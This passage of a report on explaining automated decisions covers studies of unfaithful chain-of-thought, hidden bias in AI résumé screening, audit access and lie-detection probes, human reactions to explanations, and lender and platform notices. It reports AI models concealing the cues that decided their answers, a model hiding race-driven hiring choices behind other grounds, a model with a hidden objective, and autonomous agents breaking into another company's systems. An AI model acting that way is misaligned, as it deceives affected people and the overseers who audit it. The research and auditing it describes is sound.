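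The exact percentages should be read with caution because they depend on how the reasoning is judged. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A different procedure, which first searched for telltale phrases and used other models to judge the rest, gave 83% overall. For the professor's opinion it gave 97% instead of 54%, apparently because much of the reasoning mentioned the professor without admitting that the opinion had determined the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure, perhaps because the cues were more explicit, the model had changed or the judging was more lenient.

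Young then searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the cue. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that the final answers left out the cue because the prompt asked only for one of four options, not for what had influenced the choice. In either case, a letter to an applicant is more likely to be based on the final answer than on the reasoning. If the lender keeps the reasoning, it is among the first things the applicant should ask for.

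Models also give unfaithful explanations when no cue has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses prompts without hints and looks for contradictions. Models sometimes gave the same answer to two questions whose correct answers had to differ, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but still produced unfaithful reasoning.

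### Hiring decisions with a hidden bias

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job applicants, a task that, unlike answering exam questions, involves decisions about people. They changed only the names on real résumés from the information technology sector, so that the same résumé appeared to come from a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

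Karvonen and Marks found that, with a simple prompt, four open models treated Black and white candidates, and women and men, almost equally. They then added realistic details such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For one model, Mistral Small, the difference in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The largest difference across all models and settings was 12 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. It also appeared in commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The bias disappeared when those models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

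Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written justifications for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and another language model, and found none. They then examined more closely Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, which was 10 to 11 points more likely to interview Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the name did, and each time the model gave other grounds in its reasoning and mentioned neither race nor gender.

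Pairs of queries were enough to detect the bias. To reduce it, Karvonen and Marks went inside the open models, where each piece of text corresponds to a long list of numbers, its activations, in every layer. They averaged these lists over texts that signalled one race and over matching texts that signalled the other, and used the difference to define a direction for race. They did the same for gender. While a model was reading a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

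v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages are 4 and 2, then b is 3, and every résumé gets a value of 3 along u, regardless of the name on it. The activations stay the same in all directions perpendicular to u.

This reduced the bias to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. It also worked when résumés had no names but mentioned a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. Removing names would not have prevented that bias. The texts that defined the directions were unrelated to these résumés, so the improvement is good evidence that the models had been using information about race. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

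The study treated race and gender as having two values each, and its prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real screening would use. The editing requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to a commercial model.

A rejected candidate who read all of the reasoning would have found nothing to contest. Stewart's proposal would have helped her more, because Maria's test of changing a name and rerunning the application is essentially how Karvonen and Marks found the bias. But a difference of 11 points can arise when the name changes only about one decision in nine, so most candidates who ran the test on their own application would see no change. They would learn about the bias only by pooling their results.

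### When reasoning text is useful

Some researchers think these tests make reasoning text look worse than it is. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful". Young cites a similar argument that reasoning text can help a monitor notice dangerous behaviour without describing the whole computation. This view gets some support from the best model in Young's test, which acknowledged nine cues out of ten in its reasoning.

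Whether a model reports a cue also depends on the cue's content. Young describes an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. That might satisfy someone watching for sabotage, but it would not satisfy an applicant, because the factor that decided her case may have looked helpful to the task.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that the kind of task explains some of the difference. When a problem is too hard for the model to solve without written steps, those steps have to contain much of what produced the answer. Résumé screening is different because almost any decision has a plausible justification. Most loan, job and benefit decisions seem more like résumé screening than like these hard problems.

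The evidence therefore supports a limited use of reasoning text. If the text from a lender's model includes "the applicant lives in a listed district", Ana has something specific to check and a good reason to ask for a review. If the text omits the district, she can't tell whether it affected the decision. A monitor who reads thousands of decisions can still find a pattern despite many such omissions, but Ana has only one decision to read.

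Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, training led models to exploit cues more often, but their reasoning still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

A well-meaning decision-maker could cause a similar problem. Suppose a lender notices that its model's draft letters sometimes mention an applicant's neighbourhood, and trains the model to stop. The neighbourhood might still affect the decisions, but the letters would no longer include the sentence that could have alerted an applicant or an auditor. It would be safer to leave the reasoning alone and test whether changing the address changes the decisions.

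### How much access an auditor needs

Karvonen and Marks found the bias using only queries but needed the model's internals to reduce it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) systematically study what queries can do and what requires internals. They train a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor, and vary how much of the audited model it sees, how many queries or examples it gets, and how large it is. At the lowest level of access, the probe sees only the model's output. The next level adds raw scores or probabilities, and further levels add hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output.

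They applied this to three tasks:

| Task | Models audited | Result with outputs only | What more access added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Accurate with 100 queries and a large probe | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect falsified answers | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC 0.50 | About 0.19 on average |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | AUROC 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model | 0.13 on average from one hidden layer |

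**Fairness gaps.** The fairness gap is the difference between two groups in the model's average prediction. Goyal and colleagues trained the classifiers on artificial data, pushing some towards large gaps and others towards small ones. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, and estimated the gap. For all but the smallest probes, going from few queries to many reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by at most 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined entirely by outputs, and the auditor's main difficulty is having too few of them.

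A real auditor wouldn't need a probe for this, since she could compare approval rates. Suppose a lender would approve 60% of one group and 50% of another. With 50 random applicants from each, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, as large as the gap. With 2,500 from each, it is about 1.4 points. Reading the model's hidden layers can't replace those applicants. A measured gap doesn't show why the groups differ or whether the difference is lawful.

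**Falsified answers.** In the next task, a dishonest developer receives the auditor's query but returns the model's response to a different input. To make the substitution hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues used the closest input that received the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The probe had to tell honest responses from falsified ones. AUROC here is the chance that the probe scores a random falsified response as more suspicious than a random honest one.

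When the probe was given only "approve" or "refuse", its AUROC was about 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because the word "refuse" looks the same whether it belongs to this applicant or to someone else. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the first hidden layer, closest to the input, raised it by another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but mainly when the probe had access to the model's internals.

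These steps bring the average to only about 0.69, so an auditor with this much access would still miss many falsified answers. The test also assumes that a dishonest developer hands over real activations from the substituted input, and a developer who fabricated them might be harder to catch. The proofs in *ExpProof* would expose the same fraud without access to internals, though so far only for very small models.

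Ana can also make a check that the probe could not, because she already has a real decision to compare with the test system's. If she enters the details from her file and the test system approves her, something is wrong with either the test system or the original refusal. This check works only for inputs the lender has already decided on, and only if the lender gives her the complete record.

**Lies by language models.** The last task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

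Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised the probe's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.92 with that one layer and only 100 examples, 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no hidden layers, and 0.98 with the layer and 3,000 examples. An auditor looking for lies can therefore use more data to partly make up for not having access to hidden layers, but she does best with both. The exception was Mistral, where deeper layers continued to help and more data could make up for having no hidden layers.

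The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, where models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data often made this worse, and more access sometimes did too. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie, which leaves traces in the hidden layers and is absent when a lie arises in another way.

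This is a serious problem for anyone trying to judge a model's honesty from its internals. A regulator might certify a lie detector at 0.99 and then use it on a lender's model that gives misleading reasons without being instructed to deceive. Nobody would know how well the detector worked on that model. The engineer with the X-rays had a similar problem, since her tools were most reliable for flaws someone had already thought of.

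Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks can't represent all audits, and that another method might do better with the same resources. The classifiers in the first two tasks have only five inputs. Many of the figures are the best of 64 runs, chosen by their results on the test data, which makes them somewhat optimistic. "More access" in these experiments means access to more hidden layers, and never includes the model's weights or training data.

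### What queries leave out

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published an auditing game built around a language model with a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data discovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This suggests that the additional access helped, but there were too few teams to measure how much, and the result doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. Goyal and colleagues also cite a study in which deception detectors with access to a model's internals only weakly outperformed detectors without it.

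An auditor can't try every input, and Casper and colleagues give several other reasons why queries might fail in such cases. A developer who learns what an auditor tests can adjust the model's outputs on those tests and leave the underlying flaw in place. An auditor limited to queries also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks certain outputs, she can't tell whether the model behind it is sound or the filter is hiding its faults. With full access, she can look for failures using gradients instead of trial and error, and train the model a little further to see whether unwanted abilities come back.

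Casper and colleagues also criticise companies that resist such access. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues give it some support for fairness gaps, where outputs contain nearly everything the auditor needs, but contradict it for falsified answers, where outputs alone contained nothing useful.

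An affected person's questions divide in much the same way. One query can show her whether a different address would have changed a decision, provided the output is genuine. But neither outputs alone nor an explanation generated by the same system can show her whether the system she is querying is the one that refused her. Someone with more authority has to check that for her.

Even professional auditors may get less access than the weakest probe had. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

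Companies usually defend limits on access to their models by citing trade secrets and security. Casper and colleagues propose an arrangement that would meet part of this objection, which they call de facto white-box access. The auditor can run any analysis she likes on the model's weights and activations, but only through an interface that prevents her from copying the weights. A lender could offer a court-appointed expert the same terms.

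## Experiments and interviews with people who receive explanations

Most refused applicants get only a letter and will never have an expert examine the lender's model for them, so it matters how people respond to these letters. Researchers have measured whether readers understand a decision, feel fairly treated, can tell a wrong decision from a right one, and would appeal. An explanation can improve some of these outcomes and worsen others. For example, Ana might fully understand a letter about her income and find it courteous, but not make a complaint that she would have won.

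### An imagined court ruling

In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced the results of a study on AI-assisted court decisions. According to the press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, they asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants received an explanation of how the AI worked, others received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. The researchers measured trust and the intention to appeal on seven-point scales.

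| Average score | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

Trust in the reliability of the process rose by 1.4 points, and the intention to appeal fell by 0.8 or 0.9. People who got an explanation still leaned towards appealing, with an average above 4, the middle of the scale. These averages don't show how many people would have changed their minds.

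Whether the fall is good depends on whether the court was right, which the press release does not mention. If the ruling was correct, the explanation may have saved people from a costly and hopeless appeal, but otherwise it made them more willing to accept an injustice.

The total number of appeals isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Suppose a lender refuses 100 applicants, 90 correctly and 10 by mistake, and can send any of three letters.

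| Letter | Appeals against correct refusals | Appeals against mistaken refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Reassuring explanation | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Explanation that helps people spot mistakes | 18 | 8 | 26 |

Both explanations reduce the total, and the more useful one reduces it further. But recipients leave six mistakes unchallenged after the reassuring letter and two after the useful one. A researcher has to know which refusals were mistaken to tell the two letters apart.

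People expect explanations to help them decide whether to appeal. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) reports discussions in which a participant in the United States said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another remark was that someone who gets the explanation might realise there is no reason to appeal. Participants also thought that explanations could reveal incorrect data behind a poor credit score, expose discrimination in job screening, or show people how to improve their finances. If explanations worked as participants hoped, fewer appeals would often be a good sign.

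In the Dublin results, learning how the AI worked in general reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as learning how it had reached the recommendation, with averages of 4.46 and 4.33. This suggests that the reduction had another cause. A general description might show that a system is usually reliable, which is a fair reason to be less suspicious. But it contains nothing about the individual case, so it can't help anyone find out that the court used the wrong record.

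The researchers attribute the rise in trust mainly to people's sense that the process was fair. Feeling respected was the strongest factor and accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand. This is plausible, but the percentages come from a statistical model of how the answers vary together. The three groups received different explanations, but the experiment did not vary how respectfully the court treated them. If Claudy is right, the finding is uncomfortable, because a court or lender can show respect in a letter without including anything the reader could check.

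People react to human judges in much the same way. In *External Attributions May Moderate Reactions to Procedural Justice in Legal Contexts*, Ansems, van den Bos and Mak asked 239 people to imagine being the defendant in a criminal hearing before a single judge. Those who imagined a fair procedure trusted the judge more and were less inclined to protest than those who imagined an unfair one. They had good reason to respond differently, because the procedures themselves differed in fairness. An explanation from a lender can produce the same response without changing the procedure.

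### Reasons that contain no information

If people respond well to explanations largely because giving one is courteous, an explanation without content might work nearly as well as a real one. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes a classic experiment on this, in which someone approached 120 people at a photocopier and asked to go first. The request came with no reason, a real reason (being in a rush), or the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

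| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pages | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| Twenty pages | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

For the small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For the larger favour, it worked no better than giving no reason. Each group had only about 15 to 25 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The contrast still matters for almost every experiment about explanations, because a participant who only imagines losing a court case has about as little at stake as someone who lets a stranger copy five pages. A person who has actually lost her housing benefit may read the reasons much more critically.

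Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) found in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* that explanations with no information about how an algorithm reached its results could produce about as much trust as real ones. A rise in trust is therefore weak evidence that people have learned anything. An experiment like the one in Dublin would be more informative with a fourth group that received an empty explanation.

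### Spotting a wrong recommendation

The best-known experiments on whether explanations help people notice errors involve people who use a model's advice, not people whose cases it decides. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with the help of a model in a series of experiments. Some participants could see how the model calculated its predictions, while others saw a black box that gave the same predictions. The researchers also varied the number of inputs.

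Participants who saw a transparent model with few inputs understood it well enough to predict its output better than other participants could. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely, and people who saw a transparent model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded them. They may have paid less attention to whether the apartment was unusual because they were busy with the model's arithmetic.

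This is a problem for Rudin's case for readable models, though it doesn't refute it. An expert or a regulator can take their time examining a readable model, whereas these participants had to make a series of quick estimates about other people's apartments. Ana would have one decision to think about and would know her own address. The experiments do show that understanding a model and spotting its errors are separate abilities, so testing whether people understand a model isn't enough to establish whether they can spot its errors.

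The content of an explanation can also influence how much people rely on a decision for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked people to identify someone's occupation from a short biography, and showed them an AI recommendation with the words behind it highlighted. When the highlighted words were about gender and irrelevant to the job, participants more often overrode recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. When the words seemed relevant to the job, participants relied on the recommendations more, including mistaken ones that fitted the stereotypes. The explanations affected how fair the AI seemed and how much people relied on it, but did not help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

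Refused applicants would probably make similar judgements. A letter that mentions "listed district" looks more suspicious than one that mentions debt, even though the same rule may have produced both. A lender that can choose among several truthful explanations can therefore influence how suspicious its applicants are. If a language model drafts the letters, its choice of explanation can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

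An explanation may work better when it directly addresses the algorithm's flaw. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which people without professional experience decided whether to grant parole. The cases varied by sex, ethnicity and reoffending. With AI assistance, they also varied by whether the AI recommended granting or denying parole, for 16 combinations in all. Participants saw a chart of the AI's bias across all cases. Each person made decisions both with and without the AI, so the researchers could compare the two. As the title indicates, the charts led to fairer decisions.

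The chart showed participants how the system treated whole groups, which no explanation of a single decision can do. Blattner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their work on regulators, where a summary was most useful when it concentrated on the suspected problem. However, somebody has to measure the bias before anyone can draw the chart, and the participants in this experiment could overrule the AI. A prisoner who saw the same chart would learn that the system was biased against people like him, which is a good reason to complain, but he would not learn whether the bias had changed his own result.

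### What makes a decision feel fair

Psychologists divide people's sense of justice into several parts, and Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) applied this division to algorithms in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. Procedural justice concerns how the decision-maker reached the decision, distributive justice who got what, interactional justice whether people were treated with dignity, and informational justice whether the explanation was candid and thorough. In studies of human decisions, these judgements tend to go together. A thorough explanation helps people judge the procedure, and people who think the procedure was fair are more likely to accept the outcome, even when they lose.

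Binns and colleagues ran three studies, in the laboratory and online, to see whether the same holds for algorithms. Participants read about people whom a computer had refused a loan or a promotion, charged more for car insurance, moved off an overbooked flight or locked out of a bank account on suspicion of money laundering. All the decisions were unfavourable because people most want explanations for decisions of that kind. The studies used four styles of explanation. One resembled a feature attribution, one resembled a counterfactual, one described the most similar past case, and one gave statistics about groups such as age bands.

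Binns and colleagues found that the same dimensions of justice mattered for algorithmic decisions as for human ones. Participants complained that the decisions were arbitrary, that the system generalised from other people, and that being judged this way was undignified. The style of explanation made a clear difference mainly when participants could compare several styles. When each participant saw only one style, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of the explanation. The study concludes that there may be no best style.

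The result for people who saw only one style is closer to real life, since a refused applicant usually gets only one letter. It suggests that regulators would do little to increase feelings of fairness by requiring one style over another. The styles may still differ in usefulness, since Ana could find two explanations equally fair when only one of them cites her address.

Whether people feel a decision is fair also depends heavily on whether it favours them. Pfeuffer and colleagues ran an online experiment with 929 people in which an AI system allocated resources in four situations. They varied whether the outcome was favourable and whether transparency was low, balanced or high. The outcome was the strongest predictor of whether people considered the system fair, trusted it, accepted it and would want to use it. A lender could therefore get good fairness ratings by approving more people,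 including people it should have refused. An unfavourable decision gives someone a reason to look for a mistake, but feeling that the decision was unfair is only weak evidence of one.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia compared human judges with AI judges in two experiments. People considered the human judges fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret and when the person had a hearing. The hearing has the more obvious practical value because it lets the affected person give the decision-maker information as well as receive it. Ana, for example, could say that she has moved. But the experiments measured perceived fairness, and a hearing might seem fair, at least to someone reading about it, even if the judge ignored everything the person said.

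Binns and colleagues did not test how faithfully an explanation described the model, and they acknowledge that this matters if explanations are to be more than "comforting stories". They also warn that a style of explanation could exploit cognitive biases to inflate people's sense of justice. Someone who tries several versions of a letter and keeps the one rated fairest could easily choose such a style without intending to.

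### What people want to know, and what they take in

An alternative is to answer whatever people ask, as Schmude and colleagues did in interviews with 24 participants. Before and after receiving the explanations, participants rated their understanding of the system and their confidence in their vote on whether to adopt it, both on five-point scales.

Only four of them said beforehand that they did not understand the system well, which left little room for explanations to improve the ratings. More importantly, most participants rated their understanding highly, but their own descriptions of the system varied noticeably in detail. Someone can sincerely report that she understands a system and be able to say very little about it. A better measure would be to ask participants to predict what the system would do with a different person, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did, or to give them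 a file with an error and see whether they find it.

People also ask questions that most explanations don't answer. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue that affected people need justifications as well as descriptions. "Living in a listed district takes 15 points off your score" is a description. A justification would explain why the lender may count the district at all, for example by giving evidence that repayment rates differ between districts and that no fairer input would predict them as well. Ana's former neighbours could dispute that evidence, but with only the description they could do little except move to an unlisted district.

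Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that most studies treat explanations as ends in themselves and measure their effect on perceived fairness in isolation. Yurrita says researchers should instead study explanations in relation to people's right to contest a decision. To support that right, explanations would have to cover the reasoning behind building and using the system as well as the outcome.

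This is only a proposal, and the Dublin results suggest a complication. Telling people how the AI worked made them more trusting and less likely to want to appeal. An account of how carefully a lender developed its system could have the same effect, particularly if the lender writes it. The account that Yurrita and Kolářová and Schmude propose would have to include claims that readers can dispute, such as the age of the district list or the repayment figures behind it. Even then, most readers would need help to check those claims.

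### Legal experts and a credit decision

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision and asked for their views. The experts were academics and practitioners who work on AI and law, so they might be expected to get more out of an explanation than most applicants. The explanations included SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which present similar applicants who got the opposite result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

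The experts judged the explanations against the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. They found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legality were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied. The experts' judgments of compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would let the person exercise her rights.

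A selected group of nine can't show how common these opinions are among lawyers, and newcomers to SHAP may have difficulties that a clearer chart would fix. The lawyers' criterion is more interesting than their verdicts, because they asked what someone could do with an explanation, while participants in the psychological experiments rated how it made them feel. By the lawyers' criterion, an explanation fails if it gives the reader no grounds to challenge the decision, even if it leaves them calm and well disposed towards the bank.

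Official guidance also gives some support to the experts' complaint about missing information. State and colleagues cite recommendations from the Article 29 Working Party, a former advisory body of European data protection authorities. The Working Party suggested telling people which categories of data a system uses, why they are relevant and how the system builds a profile from them. SHAP values don't show why a category is relevant.

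Another of the Working Party's suggestions looks worse given the experiments. In its example, a lender tells refused applicants that its scoring methods are "regularly tested to ensure they remain fair, effective and unbiased". This may be true, and a conscientious lender would want to say it. But an applicant can't check it and it doesn't concern her case, so if she reacts as the Dublin participants did, its main effect will be to make her less likely to appeal.

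State and colleagues also discuss how the interests of an organisation and the person it decides about can differ. The organisation may want to protect its intellectual property, while the person wants enough detail to exercise her rights. They say lawyers still need to work out whether and how explanations themselves can be contested. If they can, an applicant who suspects that her letter leaves out the real reason could challenge the letter as well as the refusal.

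### From an intention to a real appeal

Most of these experiments asked people to imagine a decision or to judge someone else's. This lets researchers give identical cases to different groups, and it let Binns and colleagues test types of explanation that hardly any organisation used at the time. But a participant who says she would appeal doesn't have to find the form, meet the deadline, wait for an answer or pay her rent without money that a court has denied her. Stated wishes can also have little to do with behaviour. Binns and colleagues cite a study of news recommendations in which users said they wanted explanations but opened the same number of articles when they got them.

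Surveys of people who have faced a real decision reveal obstacles that imagined cases leave out. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes Myers West's survey of social media users whose posts a platform had removed. The 230 who appealed had difficulties with the process. Another 245 did not appeal, and some of them said they didn't know how or didn't expect a reply. A better explanation of why the post broke the rules would not have removed either obstacle. A sentence on how to appeal might have helped the users who didn't know how, but the platform would have to answer appeals to remove the other obstacle.

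The same paper reports that Vaccaro and Karahalios examined how people challenge decisions in courts, credit scoring and insurance. They concluded that people need to understand a decision to contest it, but also need a system that supports appeals. The first claim is debatable, because Ana could contest her refusal after seeing only her stored record, without understanding how the lender weighs income against debt. But their main point, that people also need a system that supports appeals, still holds, so experiments on the wording of explanations examine only part of what determines whether someone appeals.

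Evidence about people with something at stake is scarce, even in the courts. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (July 2026) found no study of the effects on people whose cases a UK justice body had sorted, advised on or decided with the help of AI. Existing evaluations surveyed the staff who operate the systems about time saved and satisfaction, or tested the tools on narrow tasks in controlled conditions. The Dublin experiment, published four months later, does cover the people affected, but its participants only imagined being in that position.

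Studying real refusals would also be difficult because a sample may include too few mistaken ones. Suppose 5% of a lender's refusals are mistaken, and a researcher randomly sends 1,000 refused applicants one of two letters. About 50 of them would have been refused by mistake, or about 25 for each letter. If one letter led 20% of these people to appeal and the other led 40%, five people would appeal in one group and ten in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The researcher would also have to identify the 50 mistakes by checking files and rerunning the model, because counting successful appeals would miss everyone who never appealed.

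It would be more practical for researchers to plant mistakes, such as an old address or a wrong debt, in some participants' stored records. They could give each participant a life history and a refusal letter, pay for every successful appeal, and charge a small fee for every failed one. One group would also get an attribution, another a counterfactual, a third a polite paragraph with no information, and a fourth a copy of the stored record. The researchers would then measure how many of the mistaken refusals each group challenged and how many of the correct ones it left alone.

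## Deployed systems: what people were told and what inspection found

In an experiment, researchers can plant a wrong address and know what a good explanation ought to reveal. To know this for a working system, someone first has to obtain its code, data or decision criteria. Outsiders have done so a few times, so we can compare what they found with what the organisations had told people.

### How lenders choose the reasons in a refusal

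US lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. The Financial Brand's *Banks*, a trade article, reports that for years lenders used generic, government-issued checklists to do this. The US consumer finance regulator has since warned lenders that they cannot use a standard form to misrepresent their reasons, and that using AI does not exempt them.

A lender that uses a scoring model usually calculates how much each input lowered the applicant's score, ranks the inputs, and translates the worst few into standard phrases. The official commentary on Regulation B, the US rule on these notices, allows the lender to calculate these reductions by comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the cut-off, or by any other method that gives substantially similar results.

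Suppose the applicants who barely pass at Ana's lender earn 46 and owe 17 on average, and one in 15 lives in a listed district. Their average score is then 50 + 23 − 17 − 1 = 55.

| Input | Ana compared with all applicants | Ana compared with those who barely pass |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −5 | −3 |
| Debt | −2 | +5 |
| Listed district | −12 | −14 |
| Total | −19 | −12 |

A notice that listed every negative input would include Ana's debt under one comparison but not when comparing her with people who barely pass, because she owes less than they do. Both comparisons put the district first, so the commentary leaves her lender less freedom than if the lender could compare her only with people from listed districts.

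But the notice may still be terse. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, it must name a specific input that the lender considered, but need not state how or why that input counted. "Area of residence" would be enough, and would probably prompt Ana to check her address. The same paper describes notices as part of a wider framework for dealing with decisions based on inaccurate data. They work best for people like Ana, whose records are wrong. Her former neighbours would get the same reason, find their address correct, and learn nothing about the 15 points or the reason for them.

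Whether the top reasons are the right ones depends on the tool that ranks them. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests financial technology, to test tools from seven companies and several open-source tools on credit models. They judged the tools on fidelity to the model, consistency, and usability for the lender's legal tasks. A simple way to test fidelity is to change the inputs a tool names and see whether the score moves more than when other inputs change. Some tools reliably identified inputs that mattered, even in complex models, but none was best at every task.

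This result is more favorable to attributions than the theorems and image experiments would suggest. Ranking a credit model's inputs is a narrower task than predicting how it would treat a different applicant. However, the study tested tools and doesn't show how many of the notices applicants receive are accurate. A lender can still choose a poor tool or turn a good ranking into a vague phrase.

Later evidence comes partly from companies that sell these tools. Zest AI's *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) warns that inferior methods can produce inaccurate notices, and reports an experiment that it says validates the company's own method. It also argues that lenders need not limit themselves to interpretable models. Zest AI took part in the FinRegLab study and has a commercial interest in the findings, so independent tests deserve more weight.

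Lenders also have a reason to say little. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, point out that whatever a scoring company reveals to one customer is unlikely to stay confidential. They propose having a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies write the explanations. This might remove the temptation to pick a convenient reason, provided the intermediary could examine the model and did not depend on the scoring companies for its income.

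### Platforms' reasons for ads and removed posts

Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, ran an early test of the explanations behind Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button. They bought advertisements and targeted them at volunteers who had installed a browser extension that collected the explanations Facebook showed. Because the researchers had chosen the targeting criteria themselves, they could see what the explanations left out.

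Facebook's explanations of why people saw an advertisement were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. They gave at most one of the attributes the advertiser selected, and tended to give the most common one. An advertiser who wanted to hide a sensitive criterion could therefore add a very common one, such as using Facebook on a phone, and the explanation would mention the phone. Andreou and colleagues found this without access to Facebook's code. But they could check only the advertiser's criteria, not how Facebook's own system influences who sees an advertisement.

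Since September 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to file a statement of reasons in a public database when they remove or restrict content. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed in the first 100 days. They compared the statements with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a remarkable fraction of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X, formerly Twitter. They also blamed the database's structure, which did not always suit what platforms had to report.

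*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) analyzed 131 million statements from November 2023. It found some gains in transparency but concluded that compliance was still a problem, because the form gives platforms a lot of discretion over how much to disclose. A platform can fill in every required field and still give the same general reason for very different posts.

The database does not contain the posts, so a researcher can't judge whether a reason fits the case. The person who wrote the post knows what it said but can't see how the platform treated similar posts by other people. When a statement contradicts a transparency report, at least one of them is wrong, but finding out which requires access to the platform's records.

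### Rotterdam's fraud score

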